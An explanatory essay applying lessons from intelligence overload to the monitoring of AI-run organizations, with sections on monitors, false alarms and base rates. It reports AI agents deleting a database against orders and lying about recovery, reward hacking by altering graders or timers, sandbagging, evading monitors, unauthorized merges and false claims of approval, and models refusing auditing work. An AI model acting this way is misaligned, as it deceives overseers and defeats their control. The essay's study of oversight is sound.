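# Do the Lessons of Intelligence Overload Apply to Overseeing One's Own AI-Run Organization?

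## What is intelligence overload, and what is an AI-run organization?

Intelligence overload is the state in which an intelligence service collects more than its analysts can read and judge in time. American officials were worrying about it by 1971, after satellites and computers had multiplied what their services could collect over the previous decade. An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI agents do most of the work and people direct and check it. An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal over many steps, using other software. Agents leave written records of what they do, and a large organization of them produces far more records than the people in charge can read.

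The two situations look alike, so people who oversee AI agents have some reason to look for lessons in intelligence overload. But an intelligence service studies foreigners who try to hide from it, whereas an organization owns its agents, decides what they record, and can question them or run them again. No large organization yet runs wholly on AI. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies that oversaw thousands of their own agents in 2025 and 2026, and claims about a whole firm or ministry of agents are extrapolations from that evidence.

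### From collection to decision

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. A policymaker asks a question, and collectors gather material that may help answer it, such as intercepted messages or satellite photographs. Processing turns the material into something an analyst can use. A CIA briefing on the cycle gives a translated document and a description of a satellite photo as examples. Analysts then fit the pieces together, judge what is happening and what may come next, and send the policymaker a written answer.

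The intelligence cycle is less orderly in practice. According to an essay from the Royal Australian Navy on the cycle's shortcomings, military units usually collect and analyze in parallel, and answers at the strategic level tend to arrive after leaders have already worked out what they might do. A backlog makes that delay worse.

The backlog forms at exploitation, the close study of raw images or signals that comes between collection and analysis. In 1996 the House Intelligence Committee's *IC21*, a staff study of the future of American intelligence, predicted that exploitation would be "the chokepoint" for satellite imagery. The number of images was growing faster than the capacity to analyze them, and the rising cost of collection left less money for the later steps. One agency collected satellite images and another processed and analyzed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's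 *Imagery Intelligence*. It reported a consensus that the later steps and better targeting of collection needed more emphasis.

Intelligence services go on collecting more than they can read partly because a government can buy another satellite more easily than it can train a few hundred analysts. *A Review of the Intelligence Community*, a March 1971 report whose main contributor was James Schlesinger, added that the growth in raw intelligence had become a "proxy for improved analysis". A CIA history, *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, credits it as the first report to examine how technical collection was affecting the intelligence services. The 1971 report found that satellite photography had greatly improved knowledge of other countries' military capabilities, while the expansion of other kinds of collection had done much less to reveal their intentions.

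These complaints have continued. An Army article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, predicts that there will never be enough analysts to review everything that sensors gather on a battlefield. In *Drowning In Data*, the former Army intelligence analyst Martin (2026) writes that a small fleet of drones can produce hundreds of terabytes in a day and that even a burst of hiring would barely reduce the problem. His evidence that excess data harms decisions is weaker, since part of it is a survey of business leaders' opinions, which does not measure missed warnings.

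Some arithmetic shows how extra collection could do harm. Suppose that 1,000 images arrive each day and the analysts can study 800. After a year 73,000 lie unread. If collection doubles and the staff stays the same, the share that anyone studies falls from 80 percent to 40. The bigger haul is also likelier to contain the one image that matters, say with a probability of 70 percent where it used to be 50. Analysts who picked images at random would still come across it less often:

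- before the expansion, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40;
- after it, 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

These numbers are invented, and every service uses filters rather than reading at random. A filter is any step, human or automatic, that decides which records a reader sees. One that puts the right image near the top of the pile can reverse the result. The calculation still shows that a filter must separate the signal, a record that points to the event that matters, from the noise, everything else that competes for attention.

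### An organization of AI agents

An ordinary program carries out steps that someone wrote beforehand. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent as something that receives a goal and works out the steps while it runs, using its memory and whatever tools it has. The goal comes from a principal, the person or body that agents act for and that is responsible for overseeing them. In a company, the principal might be the board or a chief executive, and in a military unit, its commander.

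The principal also gives the agent authority, which Foster separates from capability. An agent that can delete a database does not necessarily have permission to delete it for every goal. But the principal does not direct each action, and an agent may pass parts of its task to other agents, so a single instruction from the principal can lead to thousands of actions by agents the principal has never dealt with. Foster observes that a continuously running agent acts between human observations. By the time someone notices a problem, the agent may have made the decisions behind it long before, perhaps with nobody watching, so people have to work from the records.

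The basic record is the transcript, which covers one agent's run and contains its instructions, messages, tool calls (requests to other software, such as a database search or a payment) and their results. If the organization keeps it, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The transcript of an agent that pays a company's suppliers might show an instruction to pay an invoice, reasoning about an amount that does not match, a query to the accounts database, a question to a second agent and then the payment. Someone who read all of it could see what the agent did and at least some of its stated reasons. They might still miss the problem because, as Foster notes, a failure can result from many decisions that each looked reasonable, sometimes made by several agents.

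Transcripts can be very long. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators working for or with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to examine after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. They gave much of the reading to other AI agents. According to the news site Semafor, many of the transcripts held millions of tokens, which are fragments of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about fifty hours to read a million tokens without pausing.

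Records pile up this fast because the software writes them as it works, day and night, and nobody has to collect them. An organization that starts a thousand more copies of an agent gets a thousand more transcripts and pays only for the computing, but its people read no faster. Foster therefore treats human attention as the scarce resource, because one person may be able to follow a single agent in detail, but not hundreds.

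The usual remedy is a monitor, a program that reads agents' records and flags some for attention. Most monitors are AI models. The monitor receives a transcript and a description of the behavior to look for, and returns a verdict or a score. Transcripts that score above a threshold go to a reviewer, a person who reads flagged or sampled records and decides what to do.

How much work this leaves depends on the base rate, which is the share of all records that contain the thing being looked for, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless records that the monitor flags by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a monitor wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 harmless transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models on transcripts that people had already labeled and found that trying harder to catch every real problem meant more false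 alarms to sift through.

So each step from collection to decision in intelligence work has a counterpart in an AI-run organization. Transcripts replace intercepts and photographs, the monitor does the first sorting, the reviewer does the analyst's job, and the principal decides. Unlike an analyst of foreign intercepts, the reviewer can also do a rerun, which means starting an agent again from a recorded point with the situation unchanged or with one thing altered.

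### Five lessons and a test for transfer

Writers on intelligence usually draw five lessons from its failures. Each rests on a mechanism, and the mechanism matters more than the slogan.

1. More collection can make it less likely that anyone reads the decisive item. Reading time stays fixed while the pile grows.
2. Signals look clear only afterwards. An investigator who knows how the story ended can pull out the few records that pointed to it. The analyst had those records mixed with others that pointed elsewhere, and did not know the ending. Studies of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 made this lesson famous, though historians dispute what caused that failure.
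3. Filters decide what people see. If a search term or a junior clerk sets an item aside, no senior analyst judges it, and the analyst seldom finds out what the filter left behind.
4. Related items sit in different hands. One office may hold an intercepted call and another a travel record, neither of them alarming alone. Secrecy rules and rivalry between agencies keep the two apart.
5. False alarms dull the response. A duty officer who has seen ninety-nine of the last hundred warnings come to nothing has good reason to take the next one lightly, including when it is true.

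A lesson transfers to an AI-run organization only if the mechanism behind it is present there; large numbers of records in both places are not enough. In the fourth lesson, for example, the mechanism kept files apart in rival agencies. It may be missing in a company, because no secrecy law stops the company from putting all its agents' transcripts in one database. Related transcripts might still go unconnected because no reader compares them, but that would be a different mechanism and would need its own evidence.

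The test also applies to the intelligence side. A service with a backlog in its files may have missed a warning for some other reason, in which case there is less of a lesson to transfer.

### Indications and warning, applied to AI

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies an intelligence method called "indications and warning" to the danger that people lose control of AI. The paper defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the result. Indications and warning dates from the Cold War, when American analysts watched for troop deployments and equipment buildups that might come before an attack.

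It depends on the distinction between an indicator, which is a development that analysts write down in advance to watch for, and an indication, which is evidence that the development is occurring. Deception by an AI system, for example, is an indicator. The paper's indication of it is a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing, created over 4,000 fake user records that masked the loss, and wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible.

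Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators. Scheming is covertly pursuing goals that the overseers do not share while appearing to comply. Manipulation is singling out and exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings, and deception is systematically creating false beliefs in people. Self-preservation is avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorized resource acquisition is obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond the system's limits. Goal misgeneralization is competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In one experiment, an agent trained on a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Model and behavior drift is a gradual loss of good behavior over repeated use.

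The indications then feed a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that agree on one indicator |
| 3, high | Incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators together, or signs that sporadic behavior is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
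| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrective measures do not work and harm occurs at scale |

The paper takes no position on the current level.

A watch list works against armies because a large attack needs preparations that take time and are hard to hide completely. Whether the method transfers to AI depends on whether AI gives similar advance signs, which is uncertain. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect that control could be lost gradually, which would give people time to notice, but they also warn that it could happen in unforeseen ways, which a watch list cannot include.

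A further difficulty, which the paper does not address, is finding this behavior outside experiments. Most of the paper's evidence comes from controlled experiments, where researchers chose beforehand what to look for and then examined the results. In a working organization, the same behavior would be recorded somewhere in a mass of transcripts, and the warning level would rise only after someone found it. A reading of 0 or 1 could mean that the agents behave well in ordinary use, or that nobody has read the relevant transcript. The paper calls for continuous monitoring of deployed systems and "persistent telemetry", a constant stream of data about their operation, and warns that AI may act too fast for people to respond. It does not discuss who would read the telemetry or whether they would have time.

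## Was overload the reason intelligence services missed warnings?

The belief that a mass of information can hide a warning owes much to the Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941. The attack took the American fleet completely by surprise, although American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year. Some historians think that noise hid the signals, some think there was hardly any signal to find, and others blame leaders who did not act on what they knew. If noise was not the problem, a service that read every page might still have missed the attack.

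### Noise or silence before Pearl Harbor

The argument that noise hid the warnings comes from *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation. She argued that the government missed the attack because it had "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not because it lacked relevant ones. Several agencies each held part of the evidence, and many messages pointed to other Japanese moves, such as an advance southward or an attack on Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of the useful evidence, and secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it. Wirtz explains in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) that Wohlstetter was correcting the harsher view of congressional investigators, who had concluded after the war that officers and policymakers could have foreseen the danger to Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. She described capable people struggling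 with ambiguous evidence.

One of Wohlstetter's examples is an instruction from Tokyo to its consulate in Honolulu to divide the anchorage into small areas and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight, the instruction looks like a plan for aiming bombs. Another example comes from the morning of the attack. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *How the Japanese Did It* (2009), an Army radar station on Oahu tracked the incoming aircraft, and the Navy found a foreign submarine at the harbor entrance shortly beforehand. The officer who took the radar report knew that American bombers were due from California and assumed the operators had seen them. The expected bombers were noise in her sense, a true fact that offered an innocent explanation. A single fact like this can lead someone to dismiss a warning, even when there is little else to read.

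David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected her account outright in *Why Weren't We Warned?* (1991). "There were no true signals," he wrote. Japan never sent a message that named Pearl Harbor as the target. It did not tell its diplomats about the plan, so the Americans could not have learned of it from the diplomatic messages they read so well. The attacking ships kept radio silence. The Americans might have learned more from messages in the main naval code, but by December 1941 they could understand only 10 to 15 percent of each one.

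Kahn also counted the messages about ship movements that American codebreakers intercepted between August 1 and December 6, and found 20 about Hawaii and 59 about the Philippines. An analyst who used those messages to guess the target would have favored the Philippines by about three to one, and would have been partly right, since Japan attacked there too within hours. Radio listeners noticed that several Japanese aircraft carriers had gone quiet, but carriers had also gone quiet in February and July, and both times they had stayed near Japan.

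Kahn objects that rival accounts rest on hindsight. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. One safeguard is to ask how often the same sign appeared when nothing followed, as Kahn did with the ship reports and the silent carriers.

Kahn and Wohlstetter disagree less than Kahn's tone suggests. Wohlstetter agreed that the signals were ambiguous, and Kahn did not deny that a few records pointed vaguely toward Hawaii. They differ over how far a record must narrow the possibilities before it counts as a signal. Kahn's position on this is stronger, because an admiral cannot keep a fleet on alert for every port that a foreign consulate asks about.

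His figures also show that the overload was in codebreaking and translation. Few qualified people knew Japanese, and some codes took days to break. On November 15 Tokyo told its Honolulu consulate to report on ships in harbor twice a week, and the Navy did not solve that message until December 3. Once messages were solved and translated, there were only 50 to 75 a day, which one person could read in a day, and officers carried the most important of them to a handful of senior officials. Fred Parker, a retired intelligence analyst, later studied naval messages that the Americans had intercepted before the attack but solved afterward. They included a reference to an oil tanker on what became the attackers' route home and an order containing the date of the attack. Kahn dismissed this as more hindsight, and he may be right that the messages would not have given away the target. But the Navy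 had collected material it could not read in time, which is a kind of overload, though clearing the backlog might not have prevented the surprise.

### Precise warnings

Six months later, the same codebreaking effort produced a major success. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) describes how the Navy's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor worked out that Japan was planning a large operation in the central Pacific, even though they could still read only a small portion of the intercepts. They reconstructed the Japanese map grid and concluded that the target, "AF", was Midway, an American-held atoll. To check, the Americans had Midway report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed his codebreakers and had his carriers waiting.

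The contrast between Pearl Harbor and Midway is central to *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), by the political scientist Erik Dahl. Dahl argues that preventing surprise takes both precise tactical intelligence, meaning information about a particular attack, and leaders willing to use it. He rejects the idea that warnings get lost in noise, along with the common advice that analysts should use more imagination and "connect the dots". According to a review from Air University Press, the Americans at Pearl Harbor lacked such intelligence, and their leaders also reacted poorly to the intelligence they had.

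Most of this literature studies only disasters. Dahl's method is better because it also examines successes, such as Midway. There was noise before Midway too, so the mere presence of noise cannot explain the failure at Pearl Harbor. To blame noise, a historian would have to show that there was more of it in 1941, or that people handled it worse.

But the comparison does not prove that precision makes the difference. Wirtz objects that good signals before a success do not show that signals were missing before a failure. He adds that the Midway warning was less certain than it looks now. AF would have meant Honolulu if the analysts had misplaced the Japanese grid by one square, and an enemy could have planted the clue. The attacks of September 11, 2001, are a harder case for Dahl. Wirtz argues that even with all the evidence gathered in one place, nobody can find an earlier report that gave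 both the form and the location of the attack, so leaders who wait for that much detail may never get it.

A specific warning may also come too late. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* notes that an army often hides its last preparations, and that a warning of ten minutes, or even three hours, gives political leaders little time to decide anything. The US Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* treats the expectation of clear, infallible details as a fallacy found throughout the Defense Department. Dahl seems right that leaders find a specific warning easier to act on, but a service may not be able to count on having one.

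### Leaders who do not listen

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major failures of warning come mainly from leaders' psychology and only secondarily from analysts who overlook data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He concluded that reorganizing an intelligence service cannot prevent such failures, because the evidence will always be ambiguous and reforms weaken over time.

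Plenty of cases support him, including two in which poor filtering was not the problem. Wirtz cites a count of 84 warnings available to Stalin before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Stalin suspected that provocateurs were behind them, and few officials dared to bring him bad news. In July 1990 Charles Allen, the American intelligence officer responsible for warning, wrote that Iraq would soon be able to occupy much of Kuwait, and took satellite images of the buildup to the National Security Council. He gave about eight days' notice, but the White House took no action to head off the invasion.

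Leaders can have good reasons to doubt a warning, however. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, expected an attack in May, and he lost credibility with his colleagues when none came. In October he was right but could not persuade them. Betts heard this account privately from another scholar, Michael Handel, so it is weak evidence of what happened among the commanders, but it shows how a false alarm can make people less likely to believe a later, correct warning.

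Betts's most useful point for designing oversight is that each remedy has its own fault. Analysts who always assume the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A permanent devil's advocate becomes easy to ignore because everyone knows that objecting is the job. If rival agencies argue their cases to a leader, the leader has to choose between experts without having their expertise.

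Applying even a sound lesson from one failure can cause the next. In 1973, officials disregarded signs of war because analysts had judged it unlikely in their finished reports. After the Cyprus crisis of 1974, a Senate committee blamed decision-makers for doing the opposite and relying on the latest raw reports at the expense of finished ones. Reorganization has a poor record too. After 1973, proposed reforms of Israeli intelligence included a special adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts listed an American counterpart for each, yet the Americans had also failed to foresee the war.

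Wirtz returned to Betts's argument nearly half a century later and largely accepted it. He builds on the propositions that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure and that such failures are inevitable. He argues that a warning must reach decision-makers in time and that they must recognize that it is their job to respond. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that a large number of men from the Middle East were attending flight schools in Arizona and asked for further investigation. The memo circulated at FBI headquarters, but nobody showed it to the director or sent it to the CIA or the White House. This looks more like a failure to pass on a warning than a failure to heed one, since the memo never reached the leaders.

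Wirtz's first proposition is hard to test. After any disaster, a determined searcher can find some record that fits, so saying that one "always" exists tells us little about whether anyone could have used it. Studies of the famous cases have a similar problem. Betts notes in a footnote that a correct warning can lead an attacker to call off the attack, which makes the analysts appear to have been wrong. Historians therefore see failures more clearly than successes, and nobody can tell from their case studies what share of missed warnings each cause explains.

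The causes are not entirely separate. Betts, who was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, recalled that even he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. A president has far less time. Some leaders who seem closed-minded in the record may have been too busy to read the warnings. Still, better reading by people lower in the hierarchy would not have changed Stalin's mind. In *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), by Immerman, Betts and colleagues, the former CIA analyst Stephen Marrin likewise blames policy more than intelligence for September 11, and calls for analysts and policymakers to work much more closely together.

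### Eight analysts and two thousand documents

In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) watched professional analysts at work to see what each one read and skipped, which case studies cannot show. Data overload was already familiar to the profession. One analyst said he had been given 24 hours to report everything known about the command structure of a country that nobody had been following. A keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and he thought he could scan 15,000 in a day.

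The researchers recruited ten analysts with between 7 and 30 years of experience and asked each to explain why the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, exploded in June 1996, and what the consequences were. The rocket exploded because software reused from a slower rocket produced a number too large for the space allotted to it. None of the analysts knew the case well. They had a database of about 2,000 documents, a keyword search and three to four hours, and they thought aloud as they worked. The researchers dropped two analysts from the results, one who studied the wrong accident and one who would not continue without a printer.

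The other eight worked in much the same way. They narrowed a search until it returned what seemed a manageable number of documents, between 22 and 419, and chose what to open from titles and dates. Each opened between 4 and 29 documents and based the briefing on one to four of them. Four of the eight relied on at least one of the nine documents in the database that the researchers had identified as especially informative.

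| Average per analyst | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 10.5 years | 11 years |
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
| Best documents opened, of nine | 3 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate statements in briefing | 0 | 1.5 |

All eight missed some of the best documents without knowing it. The search program did not indicate what it had left out.

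The briefings contained three kinds of error. Some analysts filled gaps with assumptions that are usually safe. One, for example, said insurance would cover the lost satellites, which were uninsured. Others repeated mistakes from the documents. Two analysts read conflicting explanations of why the rocket had swiveled. One noticed the conflict and chose the better source, but the other missed it and repeated the wrong explanation. He had stopped searching because, he said, "It doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions." The remaining errors came from reports that were correct when published but had become outdated. The same man said the satellites' scientific mission was over because he had read early reports but none of the later ones about plans to rebuild all four. Patterson and colleagues considered this the hardest kind of error to catch, because two good sources can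 agree on something that has since changed.

The researchers tested only eight people and gave none of them a small database for comparison, so the study cannot show how much of the trouble came from the number of documents. After checking nine other explanations, Patterson and colleagues thought persistence best explained the difference between the groups. None of the eight seems to have run out of time, since the slowest finished in 96 minutes, and they stopped when they felt ready. About 60 percent of the documents dealt directly with the accident, another 35 percent gave useful background and only 5 percent were irrelevant. The analysts went wrong while working with relevant documents, some of which were inaccurate or out of date.

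That fits the argument the same three researchers made a year later in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (2002), that quantity alone does not explain overload. The harder part is finding what is significant, which depends on the other data, the reader's expectations and the reader's goals. A report that a satellite program has ended means something different after a later report that the program has been revived. A filter that scores each item separately will miss this, however fast it is.

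The evidence suggests that overload was one of several reasons intelligence services missed warnings, and a weaker one than people often assume. It slowed the codebreakers in 1941 and probably explains why some memos went unread. But in the best-known failures, either the decisive fact was missing or leaders had ample warning and did not act on it.

### What each diagnosis predicts for a principal

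Suppose a company's agents produce two million transcripts a month, and customer records start leaking to an outside address. The company learns of the leak six weeks later from an angry customer. Each diagnosis implies a different account of what happened during those six weeks.

If Wohlstetter's account fits, an agent's transcript shows the transfer, but the transcript was one of thousands the monitor had flagged, or a reviewer found an innocent explanation for the transfer, as the radar officer did. In that case, the company should improve its filters and give its reviewers more time.

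On Kahn's account, the transfer does not appear in the transcript. The agent called a tool that moved the files, and the log contains only the tool's name and a note that the task had finished. Hiring twice as many reviewers would not help, so the company would have to record more. On Dahl's account, there would have been vague signs, such as a rise in unusual network traffic, that persuaded nobody. An investigator who could name the agent, the files and the address might have got a decision the same day, so the company should work on turning general suspicion into a specific finding.

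Betts would look for the failure higher in the organization. On the second day, a reviewer reported the leak to an executive, who asked for more evidence. The executive's product depended on the agent, and the executive remembered two earlier false alarms. A more sensitive monitor could make this problem worse by raising more false alarms. It might help more to decide in advance who must respond to a report and how much evidence is enough to pause an agent.

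If the difficulty is recognizing what is significant in context, each transcript can look fine on its own. Suppose one agent widens a permission, another exports a table for a report, and a third uploads a file. A monitor that scores each transcript separately would pass all three. To catch the problem, a person or program would have to compare the transcripts with each other and with what each agent was supposed to be doing.

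The company could tell these histories apart by finding out when a record of the leak first existed, when a person first read it, and when someone with the power to stop the agent first heard about it. It would still need to guard against hindsight, because a search through two million transcripts will nearly always find something that looks like a warning. If agents widened similar permissions four hundred times that month without harm, the change before the leak was a poor warning, even if it looks obvious now.

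## What happens when only one record in a million matters?

Widened permissions and radio silence from aircraft carriers are poor warnings because both also occur when nothing is wrong. The value of a warning sign depends on how often it appears before trouble, how often it appears otherwise, and how rare the trouble is. The same calculation applies to an intercepted message and an agent's transcript, and when the trouble is very rare, most alarms are false.

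### Rare events and false alarms

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the chance that a flagged record is truly bad. Call the base rate *p*, the false-positive rate *a*, and the detection rate, which is the share of bad records that the monitor flags, *d*. Then:

P(bad, given a flag) = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

The top line is the share of all records that are both bad and flagged. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless but flagged. When almost every record is harmless, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

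*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the rule to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake greatly outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the disease is.

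Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Catching only 70 percent of break-ins would lower the share of real alarms from 66 percent to 58, so the detection rate mattered much less than the false-positive rate. In his example, a hundred false alarms a day would leave only about 2 percent of alarms real, and he expected the security officer to start ignoring them well before that point.

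Several of the detectors Axelsson compared with this standard had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He assumed the number of break-ins rather than measuring it, and he had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. But his main conclusion does not depend on those details and holds wherever what people are looking for is rare enough.

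Suppose an organization's agents produce 10 million transcripts, and 10 of them are critical, perhaps because an agent stole a password or disabled a safeguard. A monitor that catches 90 percent of critical transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones would find 9 of the 10 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A flagged transcript would have roughly one chance in 1,100 of being critical. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, which is most of a year's work for one person. Ten minutes is enough time to read a summary or a marked excerpt, but not a transcript of a million tokens.

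The table below keeps everything the same except the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Chance that a flagged transcript is critical | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 83,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 16,700 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,670 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 112 | 168 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | about 1 in 2 | 3 |

Catching all 10 critical transcripts instead of 9 would barely change any row. The table also makes the lower rows look better than they should, since a monitor that flags fewer transcripts usually misses more of the critical ones.

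The monitor in this example is still useful, because it cuts the number of transcripts to review to a thousandth and keeps nine-tenths of the critical ones. But it misses one critical transcript, which remains among almost 10 million unflagged ones. An unflagged transcript is almost certainly harmless, mainly because almost all transcripts are.

The numbers are larger at Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures the company has published about its own agents. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. After more automated filtering, people read about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, while reading 50 takes one person about a day. Some of the flags people don't review may be correct but minor, so these figures do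 not give Anthropic's false-positive rate.

The base rate depends on what counts as bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2 percent of sessions. Some agents merged code without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. If 2 percent of transcripts were bad, about 95 percent of the flags from the monitor in the example would be correct. So an organization could find its monitor very reliable for everyday misconduct and still face over a thousand false alarms for each transcript of the kind it fears most.

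### Testing AI auditors

To measure how often a monitor is wrong, researchers need transcripts whose contents they already know. METR (2025) published MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of 21 AI models working on software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and judged 1,014 to be harmless. Most of the rest showed reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) or sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than the model can).

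METR found the reward hacking in existing runs by looking for odd scores and searching for words such as "exploit". It also looked for sandbagging but found none, so it instructed a model to underperform and used a second model to delete mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning. METR acknowledged that these sandbagging cases may therefore be easier to spot than real ones.

In October 2026 Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with five AI models as auditors. Two of them, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, had been in METR's study. The three newer ones were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson kept their prompt close to METR's so they could compare the results, and added a second collection of transcripts of agents behaving riskily while working for real users. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to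 do the auditing.

At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging. METR's best monitors had caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had altered the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass. But monitors can miss obvious cheating. In METR's tests, an agent told to speed up a program changed the clock that the grader used to time it. The monitor, a smaller model called o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

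METR used a 5 percent false-positive rate because its researchers could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. An organization with 10 million transcripts would get 500,000 false alarms. The news site OpenTools reported in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* that Hall and Thompson's auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that count assumes a 5 percent false-positive rate, about 3 or 4 percent of the transcripts must have been bad. If only one transcript in a million were critical, the same auditors would raise more than 50,000 false alarms for each real catch.

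Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The reason is that an estimate can allow for the auditor's mistakes even when nobody knows which flags are mistaken. If an auditor with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *a* flags a share *f* of all transcripts, rearranging the terms gives the base rate:

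*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Suppose an auditor catches 80 percent of bad transcripts, wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, and flags 6.5 percent overall. The share of transcripts that are bad is then (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2 percent. Calculating this doesn't require reading each flagged transcript, but people do have to label transcripts beforehand to measure the auditor's error rates.

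This works much less well for very rare behavior. If the actual false-positive rate were 5.1 percent instead of 5, the estimate in this example would fall only slightly, from 2 percent to just under 1.9. But for an organization looking for one bad transcript in a million, that error in the false-positive rate would be a thousand times larger than the rate of bad transcripts. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies to fairly common misconduct. If there were ten critical transcripts in 10 million, their auditors would neither find them all cheaply nor usefully estimate how many there were.

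### What a count of zero shows

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor it uses on its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many of them during red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behavior. No real run reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

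A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. Even if every alert had been false, the false-positive rate would have been no more than about one in 10,000, far below the 5 percent in METR's tests. But any monitor can achieve a low false-positive rate by flagging very little, and one that never flagged anything would also have reported zero alerts at the highest level. The number of alerts is therefore a much better measure of the reviewers' workload than of what the monitor missed.

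A count of zero is stronger evidence when the monitor's detection rate is higher. If there were *k* scheming runs and the monitor had a chance *d* of catching each, it would miss them all with probability (1 − *d*) to the power *k*. A monitor that catches 90 percent would miss two such runs only 1 percent of the time, so a zero would be good evidence that there was at most one. A monitor that catches half would miss all of five runs about 3 percent of the time. If it catches only one in a hundred, because the agents are good at hiding, then 300 scheming runs could all go unnoticed about 5 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that misses are independent. If one trick always gets past the monitor, an agent could use it in thousands of runs and the count would still be zero.

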